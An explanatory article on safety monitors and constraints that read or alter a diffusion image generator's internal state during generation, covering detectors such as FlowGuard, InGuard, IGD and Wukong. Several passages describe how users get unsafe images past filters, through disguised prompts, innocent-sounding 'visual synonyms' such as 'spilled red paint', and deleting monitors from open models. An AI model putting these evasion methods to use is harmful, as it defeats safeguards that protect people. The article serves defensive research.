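# Safety defences that monitor or constrain a diffusion model's internal state while it generates an image

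## What does it mean to guard an image generator from the inside?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Most current text-to-image systems work this way, including the open Stable Diffusion family, which appears in much of the safety research, and newer systems such as FLUX, Qwen-Image and Z-Image. People can use these systems to make pornographic, violent or otherwise forbidden pictures, and sometimes get such pictures without asking for them. The usual safeguards check the user's words before the model starts or the picture after it finishes. Other defences work on the dozens of intermediate calculations in between. Some read these calculations for signs of an unsafe picture and halt the run, while others alter them so that a different picture comes out.

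### From prompt to picture

Given the prompt "a chef slicing a ripe tomato", a neural network called a text encoder turns the words into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. These vectors, called the prompt's embeddings, are the only information about the text that the rest of the system receives.

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation needed for diffusion by running it on a compressed array of numbers, the latent, which a decoder network turns into pixels at the end. In Stable Diffusion, a 512×512 colour picture holds 786,432 values, while its latent is a 64×64 grid with four numbers per cell, or 16,384 values (datahacker.rs, *LLM_log #014*).

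To train the model, developers take a real image, compress it into a clean latent $z_0$, and mix in random noise. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, write the noisy latent at step $t$ as

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. It is the product of the factors $(1-\beta_s)$ up to step $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the amount of noise that a fixed schedule adds at step $s$. The latent is almost clean when $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is near 1 and almost pure noise when it is near 0. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.25$, the picture has weight 0.5 and the noise has weight 0.87. The network receives $z_t$, the step number and the prompt's embeddings, and is trained to predict the noise by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that was added.

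Generation runs in the other direction, starting from noise. For the chef and the tomato, the system draws a grid of random numbers, the network predicts the noise in it, and a small program (the scheduler) uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. The prediction and update then repeat, often for about 50 passes in total, and each pass is one denoising step. The notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* implements the whole loop in a few lines of code. Some newer models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, use a variant with a different mixing formula (flow matching), but they keep the step-by-step loop.

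Two features of this process matter for safety. First, a different random start gives a different chef in a different kitchen, so the same prompt can produce a harmless picture on one run and an objectionable one on the next. Second, anyone who has $z_t$ and the predicted noise can solve the equation above for $z_0$. The result is called the clean-latent estimate, and it approximates the finished latent while generation is still under way.

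### Inside one denoising step

At every step the latent passes through many layers, and each layer outputs an array of numbers, its activations. The Harvard slides *stable diffusion a tutorial* describe the older design, the U-Net, in which the layers shrink the grid and then enlarge it again, with "skip connections" that carry detail across at each scale. A diffusion transformer, the newer design, treats the latent as a sequence of small patches, or image tokens. A defence can use the activations in either design, but their shapes and locations differ.

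In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the words reach the picture through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network computes the queries $Q$, one for each position in the grid, from the image features, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the prompt's embeddings. The product $QK^T$ scores every position against every word, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each position receives a blend of the words' values in those proportions. The weights form the attention map. Much of the weight is likely to fall on "tomato" where the tomato is taking shape, so that word's part of the map gives a rough outline of the object.

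Self-attention uses the same formula, except that the keys and values also come from the image's own features. It lets distant parts of the picture depend on one another, so the two halves of the sliced tomato come out the same red.

One more ingredient acts on the network's output. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without its conditioning information, by randomly dropping that information from some training examples. At generation time the system runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

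$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

With the scale $s$ at 0 the prompt has no effect, and with $s$ at 1 the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$.) In practice the scale is much higher; 7.5 is a common setting for Stable Diffusion. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that stronger guidance makes the samples match the request better but also resemble each other more, so our chef will almost certainly have a tomato, but the kitchens will start to look alike.

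A defender can use the gap between the two runs to isolate what the prompt contributes to the picture, and this requires no extra runs because the system already does both. Users rely on the same mechanism when they type a "negative prompt", which replaces the empty one and pushes the picture away from whatever it names.

### Three places to put a safeguard

| Place | What a defence can read there | What it lacks | When it acts |
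|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The words or their embeddings | How this model and this random start will turn them into a picture | Before any denoising |
| Denoising | Latents, predicted noise, activations, attention maps | Fine detail, which has yet to form in the early steps | Part-way through |
| Finished image | The picture a user would receive | The model's internal signals | After every step has run |

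A prompt's wording is a poor guide to what a model will draw. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) showed this with I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a test set that later papers use constantly. It contains 4,703 prompts written by real users, which the researchers found by searching a public gallery for images in seven categories such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. An automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time. The true share is lower, because the image classifiers behind that figure over-flag at a rate the researchers put at roughly 9%, but this error is far too small to explain the gap. The researchers also tried the plain phrase "[country] body" for 50 countries. Over 75% of the images for Japan contained nudity, against an average of 35%, and a filter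 could not have predicted the difference from the wording. They traced it to the training data, where images close to the phrase "japanese body" were almost all inappropriate.

A classifier trained to recognise not-safe-for-work text does not solve the problem either. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a general classifier, not one made specifically for image prompts. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it caught about 25% of the unsafe ones. Latent Guard and GuardT2I, two detectors built for image generators, caught about 40%. The classifier also flagged 38% of 1,600 near-boundary prompts, which are harmless requests that closely resemble forbidden ones (a mild example is a chef with a knife and red juice on the board). Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and several of their unsafe collections consist of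 prompts designed to slip past safeguards, so these are hard conditions for a text filter. Still, the classifier both missed unsafe prompts and flagged harmless ones, and changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Attackers can make matters worse by disguising a prompt with misspellings, synonyms or near-gibberish that the text encoder still maps to the forbidden idea. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the disguise should disappear inside the model, because a disguised prompt only works if it drives the network towards the same kind of picture. They plotted data for sexual prompts from I2P and disguised versions of them in two dimensions. The embeddings of the two groups formed separate clusters, but the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicted for them overlapped heavily. This is suggestive evidence from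 one model and one attack, which was not designed to fool a detector that reads predicted noise.

A check on the finished image doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, because it examines what the user would get, but it can't run until generation is complete. On one consumer graphics card, Li and colleagues measured 6.6 seconds for a full run of the model SDXL and 1.9 seconds for a run that stopped after step 15 of 50; for Z-Image the figures were 62 and 23 seconds. Those savings apply only to the requests that a monitor stops, so a service with few unsafe requests would save little overall. Developers also can't simply run an existing image filter earlier, because standard image classifiers performed close to random guessing on half-finished, noisy images when Yang and colleagues tested them in *FLOWGUARD*.

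The Alibaba paper *InGuard* (2026) adds that both outer checks usually end in a refusal, even when a small adjustment would have given the user an acceptable picture.

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can delete a monitor from the generation loop as easily as they can delete a safety checker for finished images. Stable Diffusion shipped with such a checker, and Schramowski and colleagues found a public website producing pictures that it would have withheld.

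### Stopping a picture, changing it, or changing the model

An in-generation monitor is a detector that reads a signal from the denoising process, such as the predicted noise, the clean-latent estimate or a layer's activations, and returns yes or no. If it returns yes, the system abandons the run. Otherwise, the user receives exactly the picture that the unguarded model would have made. A monitor can therefore fail in two ways, by blocking a harmless picture, such as one of a chef, or by letting an unsafe one through.

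A constraint always lets the run finish but changes the internal state along the way. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues proposed alongside I2P, is an early example. It makes an extra noise prediction for a written list of unwanted content and pushes the picture away from that content. Other constraints edit attention maps or push activations in a chosen direction, which is called steering. When a constraint fails, the failure is harder to spot than a refusal. The chef's knife might disappear, or the tomato might lose its colour, and the user may never learn why. On an unsafe request, the forbidden content may survive in a weaker form.

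Weight edits belong to neither group. Developers retrain or rewrite part of the network before anyone uses it, so that it can no longer draw a given concept. Erased Stable Diffusion is a well-known example. Such an edit needs no extra code during generation and is present in every copy of the edited model. It also affects every later request, including those with nothing to suppress. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey, gives the example of a developer who wants to remove the English Springer Spaniel and ends up with a model that draws all dogs badly. The survey uses "concept erasure" for both weight edits and constraints, which can mislead, because a constraint doesn't erase anything from the model, and turning it off restores the original behaviour.

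Real systems mix these approaches. *InGuard* refuses the plainly unsafe prompts, adjusts the embeddings of the doubtful ones, and then has a monitor check the latent midway through generation in case the adjustment failed.

### How researchers keep score

A monitor usually produces a number, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a run stops. The true-positive rate is the share of unsafe requests the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true-positive rate means little on its own, and careful papers report it at a fixed false-positive rate, often 5%. Even at that rate, a monitor can stop more harmless runs than unsafe ones if unsafe requests are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are unsafe, a monitor with a 95% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate would stop 95 unsafe runs and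 495 harmless ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter to a service, where false alarms have to be rare.

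For constraints and weight edits, the main safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that still produce the forbidden content, so lower is better. Some papers report an "erasure success rate". As Xie and colleagues define it, this likewise counts the images in which the concept still appears, so lower is also better, despite the name.

Since a constraint can damage harmless pictures, researchers also measure image quality. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a large batch of generated images with real photographs, using statistics of the features extracted by an image-recognition network. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the photographs. The CLIP score uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to rate how well a picture fits its prompt, and a higher score is better. Schramowski and colleagues caution that such scores do not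 necessarily match users' preferences. The harmless prompts and reference photographs commonly come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, each with five human-written captions.

COCO captions are easy to tell apart from pornography, so a low false-positive rate on them is weak evidence of how a monitor handles near-boundary prompts. *InGuard* ran I2P's pornographic prompts through five current models, and only 3% to 16% of the resulting images were pornographic. A study that labels every I2P prompt as unsafe will therefore credit a monitor for stopping many runs that would have produced harmless images. Li and colleagues label prompts this way deliberately, because they want to stop risky requests whether or not they would have succeeded. Scores from such studies are not comparable with scores from studies that label the finished images, because the two measure different things.

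## How early can a model's internal state reveal what the picture will show?

Acting early lets a monitor save the most computation and gives a constraint more of the picture to change. It requires predicting, at step 5 or 10 of 50, what the finished picture will show. The most direct basis for that prediction is the clean-latent estimate, which is the model's estimate of the finished latent, updated at each step, but it is inaccurate in the early steps.

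### Solving for the finished latent

The estimate comes from the training formula, $z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$. Putting the network's prediction $\hat{\epsilon}$ in place of the true noise, subtracting the noise term and dividing by $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ gives:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

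To find out how wrong it can be, take a latent made by adding noise to a known picture, so that the true $z_0$ is available, and subtract:

$$\hat{z}_0 - z_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t}}\;(\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon})$$

The square root multiplies every error in the noise prediction, and it is large when the latent is mostly noise. Suppose one number in the latent has a true clean value of 0.8 and the noise is −0.5, but the network predicts noise of −0.4, an error of 0.1.

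| $\bar{\alpha}_t$ | Noisy value | Multiplier | Estimate (truth: 0.8) | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (early) | −0.417 | 9.95 | −0.19 | about 1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.033 | 1.73 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 0.81 (late) | 0.502 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

In the first row the estimate has the wrong sign. A noise error of 0.1 is also easy to achieve at that point, because the noisy value is almost pure noise. A program with no information about pictures could return the noisy value, −0.417, as its noise prediction and be off by only 0.08. Its clean estimate would be close to zero for every picture.

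A trained network does better than that, but its early estimates still decode to blurry images. It is trained to minimise squared error, which it does best by predicting the average of all the clean latents that could have produced the noisy one. For the chef and the tomato, an early estimate therefore blends many kitchens and poses.

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, decoded the model's estimate of the final image at every fifth step of 50 and compared it with the finished image, using the cosine similarity of the two pictures' CLIP features (1 is the maximum). The similarity rose steadily in all three versions of Stable Diffusion tested. In all three, it had passed 0.90 with 15 steps left, when 70% of the run was complete, and 0.95 with 10 steps left. The estimate is a faithful preview by then, but a classifier may need a similarity far below 0.90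 to recognise a nude figure, so a detector could start working much earlier.

### When does the outcome become fixed?

An early estimate can be vague because the outcome is not yet determined, or because it is determined but hard to compute. The reason depends on the sampler, the procedure that carries out the steps. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step, while others are deterministic, so the prompt and the starting noise fix everything that follows.

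*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) illustrates the difference with a toy problem in which every run ends in one of two clusters. When the sampler adds fresh noise that erases all trace of the starting point, the final cluster is undetermined until a short window partway through the run, and clear after it. When the sampler is deterministic, the starting point determines the cluster.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate when the window occurs. Their test is to run a noisy sampler part of the way, copy the half-finished state, let the two copies continue with independent noise, and check whether they end in the same class. With two equally common classes, copies made at the very start agree half the time, as coin tosses would, and copies made near the end always agree. In the notation used here,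 the switch falls where

$$\Lambda\,\bar{\alpha}_t = 1$$

$\Lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction in which it varies most, which in this set-up is also the direction that separates the classes. Adding noise shrinks that variance to $\Lambda\bar{\alpha}_t$, and the noise obscures the class when $\Lambda\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls to about 1, the level of the noise.

If $\Lambda$ is 100, the switch comes at $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.01$, the same value at which the one-number example failed. The two results are compatible because a difference spread over thousands of values can stand out from the noise even when no single value does. This is the main reason to expect that early detection can work. It also implies that broad differences, which involve many values, emerge before small details.

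Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, checked this order in a trained model that generates 32×32 pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as horse and truck. Khilar generated 320 images with a noisy sampler, paused each at 12 noise levels, and restarted it 12 times from every pause, for 46,080 restarts in total. Khilar treated an image's class as decided once no more than one restart in 12 ended in a different class from the original run, provided the same was true at all the lower noise levels. The choice between vehicle and animal was decided at roughly twice the noise level at which the specific animal was decided. The ratio ranged from 1.75 to 2.5, depending on how strictly "decided" is defined.

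Khilar calls the share of restarts that end in a given class the committor, a term from chemistry and physics. For a noisy sampler, it limits early detection. If half the continuations from some state are unsafe, a detector can't determine from that state whether the current run will be unsafe. A deterministic sampler has no such limit in principle, since all 12 restarts would be identical, but the detector still has to predict the result of the remaining steps without running them.

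A detector trained on noisy images can do much better than chance even when the noise is heavy. Khilar's classifier, trained this way, chose the correct class out of ten 64% of the time when $\bar{\alpha}_t$ was 0.5 and 34% of the time when it was about 0.06, compared with 10% for guessing.

These pictures are tiny, they come from a model that takes no prompt, and the preprint has a single author. In a text-to-image model, a prompt like "a chef slicing a ripe tomato" settles the broad class before the first step. Finer details remain open, such as the pose, the clothing, and whether the red on the board looks like juice or blood. If text-to-image models also settle coarse features before fine ones, much of what matters for safety is decided in the later steps.

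In *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) tracked how much uncertainty about the class remains given the noisy state (its conditional entropy). They found that class-specific features emerge at the noise levels where this uncertainty changes fastest. Their tests included a text-to-image system, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method can also follow one distinction at a time, such as a single class against all the others. Their theory gives reason not to expect a universal step number, because the window in which these features emerge becomes sharper as the data gain dimensions under one common noise schedule but not under another.

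Experiments that disturb the sampler show the same order. *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) divides generation into eight windows and reports how much a disturbance in each changes the result. In the image model JiT-B, a disturbance in the first window moved the picture's average pixel value about 177 times as far as one of the same nominal strength in the last window. For a fine pattern, the ratio was about 26. An early correction is therefore powerful, but a mistaken one can rearrange the whole picture.

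### What a simple classifier can read at step 5

A detector can do better by reading activations than by relying on the clean-latent estimate. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it. Li and colleagues subtracted one layer's unprompted activations from its prompted ones and fitted a linear classifier to a compact summary of the difference. They did this on five generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, XL and 3.5 Medium, and Z-Image), varying the step and the layer.

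At a 5% false-positive rate, a detector using only step 5 of 50 caught 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts. Using only step 15, it caught 92.2% of unsafe prompts overall, and using steps 5, 10 and 15 together, it caught 94.5%. This suggests that most of the signal a detector can use is present after a tenth of the run, when the decoded image is still a poor preview of the final picture.

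The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of step. On SDXL, the earliest layer tested caught 73.6% of nudity prompts and the middle block caught 97.6%. On Z-Image, the figures for violence were 42.4% at the first layer and 95.5% at layer 14. A plausible reason, at least for a U-Net like SDXL, is that the grid is smallest in the middle of the network, so each position there summarises a large part of the picture. The best layer varied between generators and concepts, so a developer has to search for it again with each new model.

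The step-5 result looks weaker when the threshold has to be chosen in advance. For those comparisons, Li and colleagues set the 5% threshold on the same 300 harmless prompts they used to measure false positives, which the operator of a real service can't do. They also tried choosing a threshold on a separate set of 200 harmless prompts, aiming to flag at most 7.5%. Step 5 alone then flagged 15.9% of the harmless test prompts, step 10 flagged 13.5% and step 15 flagged 10.4%, while the three steps combined flagged 4.2%. Step 5 ranks prompts well, but its scores shift too much between sets of harmless prompts for a fixed threshold to be reliable.

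Li and colleagues label prompts rather than images, so their 88.4% measures how well the model's internal state at step 5 reveals the request. The network has the full prompt from the first step, so at step 5 the classifier may be detecting little more than the network's processed version of the prompt. That is still useful against disguised prompts. Showing that step 5 reveals the picture would require running a single prompt from many random starts and checking whether the scores identify the runs that produce unsafe images.

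### Innocent wording and late convergence

Early reading is least reliable when a harmless request leads to an unsafe-looking picture. In *AEGIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "visual synonyms", harmless phrases that produce images resembling forbidden content, such as "spilled red paint" in place of blood. These phrases are ordinary English, unlike many disguised prompts, which are close to gibberish. Without any defence, Stable Diffusion 1.4 turned 98% of the nudity synonyms and 65% of the violence synonyms into images that automatic classifiers flagged as unsafe.

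Huang and colleagues followed these runs from the inside. They chose an anchor prompt, "A photo of a bloody violent scene", and compared the activations it produced with those of each test prompt, layer by layer and step by step:

$$S_{l,t}(c) = \cos\!\big(h_l(z_t^{c}, t, c),\; h_l(z_t^{\text{anc}}, t, c_{\text{anc}})\big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$, $c$ is the test prompt and $c_{\text{anc}}$ is the anchor, and each prompt has its own latent. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that harmless prompts were at 0 and openly unsafe prompts from I2P were at 1. The synonyms' scores began close to 0 and rose towards 1 part-way through the run. They place this rise at "intermediate" steps in one passage and at "late" steps in another, so its timing is not very precise.

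Huang and colleagues fitted a classifier to the similarity scores from every layer and step, with a penalty that discards all but the most informative scores. Strong signals for openly violent prompts came from the early layers, while the signal for prompts that used synonyms was concentrated in deep cross-attention layers. A developer who tunes a monitor only on explicit prompts might therefore pick the wrong layer as well as the wrong step.

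A monitor that checks only at step 5 could pass a run that starts from "spilled red paint" because its activations still resemble those of a harmless prompt, and would then miss the paint beginning to look like gore at step 25. It is hard to say how often this would happen, because the measurement is an average resemblance to one anchor, and a classifier trained on synonyms might separate the synonyms from harmless prompts sooner. Some ambiguity will remain in any case, because the details that turn a picture of harmless red paint into something else form late.

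Later checks could catch what an early check misses, but each one adds false alarms. Three independent checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would together stop about 14% of harmless runs. Li and colleagues avoid this by storing the readings from steps 5, 10 and 15 and making a single decision from all three. This improves accuracy but leaves the last 35 steps unmonitored.

Han and Lee, whose system corrects a run instead of stopping it, varied the number of steps between checks. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety declined gradually as the gap grew to five steps, then sharply at six. On Stable Diffusion 3, which they ran for only 28 steps, the sharp decline began once the gap exceeded four. They attribute this to unsafe content that emerges and spreads between checks.

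### How the prompt reaches the picture in a diffusion transformer

The synonym results come from a U-Net. FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer, has no separate cross-attention layers. It puts the prompt and image tokens in one sequence, where each token can attend to all the others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, measured how much attention flows between the groups of tokens at each step, averaged over ten prompts.

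In the first three steps, the dominant flows were within the prompt and, in the blocks that mix text and image most, from the prompt to the image. After that, the image tokens drew mainly on one another. Yang and colleagues conclude that unsafe meaning enters during those first steps, the "start-up stage", and that exchanges among image tokens then amplify it. When the model edits an existing picture, the reference image, which it also receives as tokens, remains the dominant influence for most of the run. Unsafe material in that image can therefore keep entering the output long after a start-up check.

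This finding can be consistent with the late turn in the synonym runs. The phrase "spilled red paint" can introduce paint into the image in the first three steps, and the paint can come to resemble blood only later, as parts of the image influence one another. The two teams also studied different models and measured different quantities. Attention weights measure how strongly the image draws on the prompt, but they don't measure what information it takes from the prompt. Ten prompts is also a small sample.

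### Readable information and information the model uses

Activations sometimes contain information that a classifier can extract but the network doesn't use. For instance, they might contain a trace of the word "nude" that no later layer acts on. A monitor can use this trace as long as it correlates with unsafe pictures, although an attacker may be able to remove the trace without changing the picture. A constraint can't use it, because changing information that the network doesn't use won't change the image. Altering the information and checking whether the picture changes shows whether the network uses it.

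Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Cross-attention consists of many parallel units called heads. Each has a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ that converts a word's embedding into a change in the image features. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into simple components:

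$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Component $i$ responds to one direction $u_i$ in the text embeddings and contributes to the head's output along one direction $v_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. To find the components associated with a concept, Bae and colleagues compared pairs of prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", and ranked the components by how much their responses differed between the two prompts.

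They then set the top-ranked components to zero and generated images. Removing the top 15% to 20% eliminated the concept. For nudity, the model produced clothed figures or empty scenes, and the rest of the picture changed little. Removing more than 30% could damage overall image quality. They also tried the reverse, keeping only the selected components. For neon light this left glowing outlines, but for nudity it left complete human figures in their surroundings. The components that carry nudity therefore seem to help draw people in general, which is a problem for any defence meant to suppress nudity without suppressing people.

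Removing the information changed the picture, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses it than a classifier's accuracy is. But Bae and colleagues altered the matrices for the whole run, so their result can't show which steps matter.

Yang and colleagues' experiments on FLUX.1 are relevant to timing. Their defence finds the image patches that resemble stored examples of unsafe content and disrupts them, partly by adding noise during the start-up stage only. They compared this with a version that applies the disruption at every step. The first row of the table uses 1,039 prompts designed to get past safeguards, and the other two rows use 99 prompts per concept.

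| Concept | Unsafe images, no defence | Noise in early steps only | Disruption at all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 43.2% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Blood | 68% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Weapons | 72% | 40% | 35.5% |

Disrupting those patches early on removed most of the nudity and close to half of the blood and weapons, so the model clearly uses what is in them at that stage. Extending the disruption to the later steps removed a further 25 percentage points of the blood, so a large part of the effect on blood lay outside the start-up stage. That fits the late turn in the synonym runs, though the blood figures rely on an automatic image-text score.

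## How does a monitor decide to stop a picture before it is finished?

A monitor needs a signal, a classifier that turns the signal into a score, labelled examples for training the classifier, and a rule for when a score should end the run. Researchers have chosen differently on all four. Of six detectors published since 2024, three classify a rough preview of the picture, and three classify numbers from inside the network without forming a preview.

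### Classifying a preview

*Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents Latent Variable Defense, a system for video generators. Discarding a generated video wastes far more computation than discarding a still image. At each early step, the system estimates the clean latent, decodes it into a rough clip and uses a classifier to label the clip unsafe (1) or harmless (0). The classifiers start from VideoMAE, a network pretrained on video. Pang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of the 50 steps and five kinds of unsafe video (distorted, terrifying, pornographic, violent and political), for a total of 250 per generator. They relied on a deterministic sampler.

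To get labels, the researchers made 2,112 suspect videos with the generator MagicTime and recruited people online to rate them. Of these participants, 403 gave usable ratings of 30 videos each. After data cleaning, 937 videos counted as unsafe. The researchers labelled the videos from two more generators, AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, themselves.

When tested on one category at a time, the classifiers for MagicTime and AnimateDiff could be almost perfectly accurate from the first step. VideoCrafter's first estimate is a jumble, and its classifiers were about 80% accurate at that step and about 95% accurate from the second step onwards. Results for violent and political videos fluctuated more from step to step. Pang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples; MagicTime had produced only 39 political videos.

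Training hundreds of classifiers for every new generator is a heavy burden. FlowGuard, the system in *FLOWGUARD*, uses a single classifier for many generators. Their latents differ in shape and meaning, so Yang and colleagues first convert them all into small ordinary pictures. The generator's own decoder could do this, but it is slow and needs a lot of memory, and they replace it with a linear formula:

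$$\hat{x}_t = W z_t + b$$

Each generator has its own $W$ and $b$, fitted to match the real decoder's output as closely as possible. The smallest of these linear decoders has 12 parameters, the number needed to turn the four numbers in a latent cell into red, green and blue values. The resulting 128×128 pictures are blurry and have inaccurate colours, but 100 training pairs were enough to make them recognisable.

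FlowGuard applies the formula to the noisy latent $z_t$ rather than the clean-latent estimate, so the preview is noisy too. A low-pass filter removes some of the noise. It uses a Fourier transform to separate the preview into coarse patterns, such as the outline of our chef, and fine ones, such as the weave of the apron, and discards the fine ones. This removes more noise than content, because random noise affects every scale while most of what makes a scene recognisable is coarse.

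The filtered preview goes to a vision transformer, an image classifier already trained on ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues trained it further in four stages, from clean previews to noisy ones, because starting with very noisy previews might teach it chance patterns in the noise instead of signs of unsafe content. The first stage used previews from steps 30 to 49 of 50, and the last used only steps 20 to 30. Training also penalised the classifier for giving different scores to different steps of the same run.

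The effect of the stages was measured with the F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged runs that are unsafe. A version trained without stages reached 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 but fell to 0.67 at step 49, when the picture is almost finished. The full version improved steadily from 0.75 at the earliest step tested to 0.95 at the last. Without the stages, the classifier had apparently learned what unsafe content looks like at only one noise level.

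At step 20, FlowGuard caught 88% to 94% of the unsafe images from the five generators used in its training, and a smaller share from some others. Yang and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, but the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that FlowGuard wrongly flagged about 8% to 20% of the safe images from those five generators. Ready-made image filters were less accurate, but they had not been trained on noisy previews, so the comparison is better evidence for such training than for FlowGuard's particular design.

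*InGuard* also has a detector for the middle of the run, but this one needs no pixels, because it classifies the clean-latent estimate directly. The five generators in its tests include recent flow-matching models, for which the estimate has a simpler form. With $t$ now running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean), the latent lies on a straight line between the two:

$$x_t = t\,x_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,x_{\text{noise}}$$

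The network predicts the velocity $v = x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{noise}}$, and rearranging gives the estimate:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{clean}} = x_t + (1-t)\,\hat{v}$$

With the clean value of 0.8 and noise of −0.5 from the earlier example, the true velocity is 1.3, and the latent value at $t = 0.25$ is −0.175. If the network predicts a velocity of 1.2, the estimate is −0.175 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.725, so an error of 0.1 in the velocity becomes an error of 0.075 in the estimate. The multiplier never exceeds 1, whereas it was almost 10 in the early row of the noise-prediction example. Early estimates are still poor because the velocity depends on the finished picture and the network's early predictions of it have larger errors.

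The classifier is ConvNeXt-Base, a standard image network with 88.6 million parameters. Its first layer takes three colour channels, so the Alibaba team replaced it with one that accepts the latent's channels. They then ran two copies of the network on photographs. The "teacher" stayed fixed and received each photograph in its usual form, while the "student" received the photograph's compressed latent and learned to produce matching features. This taught the student to extract image content from latents before it saw any safety labels. Finally, the team fine-tuned the student on latents from generation runs, since estimates made halfway through a run may not resemble compressed photographs. Three outputs cover pornography, gore and five copyrighted characters.

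In one example from *InGuard*, SpongeBob at a vintage computer is recognisable in the estimate by the third or fourth of nine steps, when the latent still looks noisy. *InGuard* reports that the detector performs nearly as well as a filter on finished images and avoids 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps on the requests it stops. The upper figure matches stopping a nine-step run after step 4. The better-known safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% is for the whole system, including the prompt classifier and the edits to embeddings, so it can't be credited to the detector alone.

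### Classifying the network's own numbers

IGD (In-Generation Detection) has the simplest design of the six. Yang and colleagues (a different group from the FlowGuard team) took the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50, flattened it into a list of 16,384 values, and fed it to a five-layer network that outputs safe or unsafe. They trained the network on 2,800 prompts, made up of 200 from each of I2P's seven categories and 1,400 captions from COCO.

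IGD was right 91% of the time on 647 new I2P prompts and an equal number of COCO captions, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 94% of the time on a mix of captions and sexual prompts disguised by five attack methods. To catch 95% of the undisguised I2P prompts, however, IGD would have to wrongly flag 26% of the captions. Estimates of this false-alarm rate are also unstable. For I2P's sexual category alone, it was 26% on a sample of 100 prompts and 6% on a different sample of 200.

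IGD's classifier has to learn which of the 16,384 values matter. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) instead reuses what the generator has already learned about how words relate to regions of a picture. Its detector, Wukong, lets a U-Net run as usual until step 10 and takes the image features just before the last cross-attention layer. It then applies that layer's own matrices with the roles of words and image reversed, so the queries come from seven fixed words, one for each of I2P's categories, and the keys come from the image. Each word's weights therefore add up to 1 across the picture and show where that category fits best. If the red on the chef's board is turning into blood, the weights for the violence word should be higher there. The calculation doesn't use the user's prompt directly, though the prompt has already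 shaped the image features.

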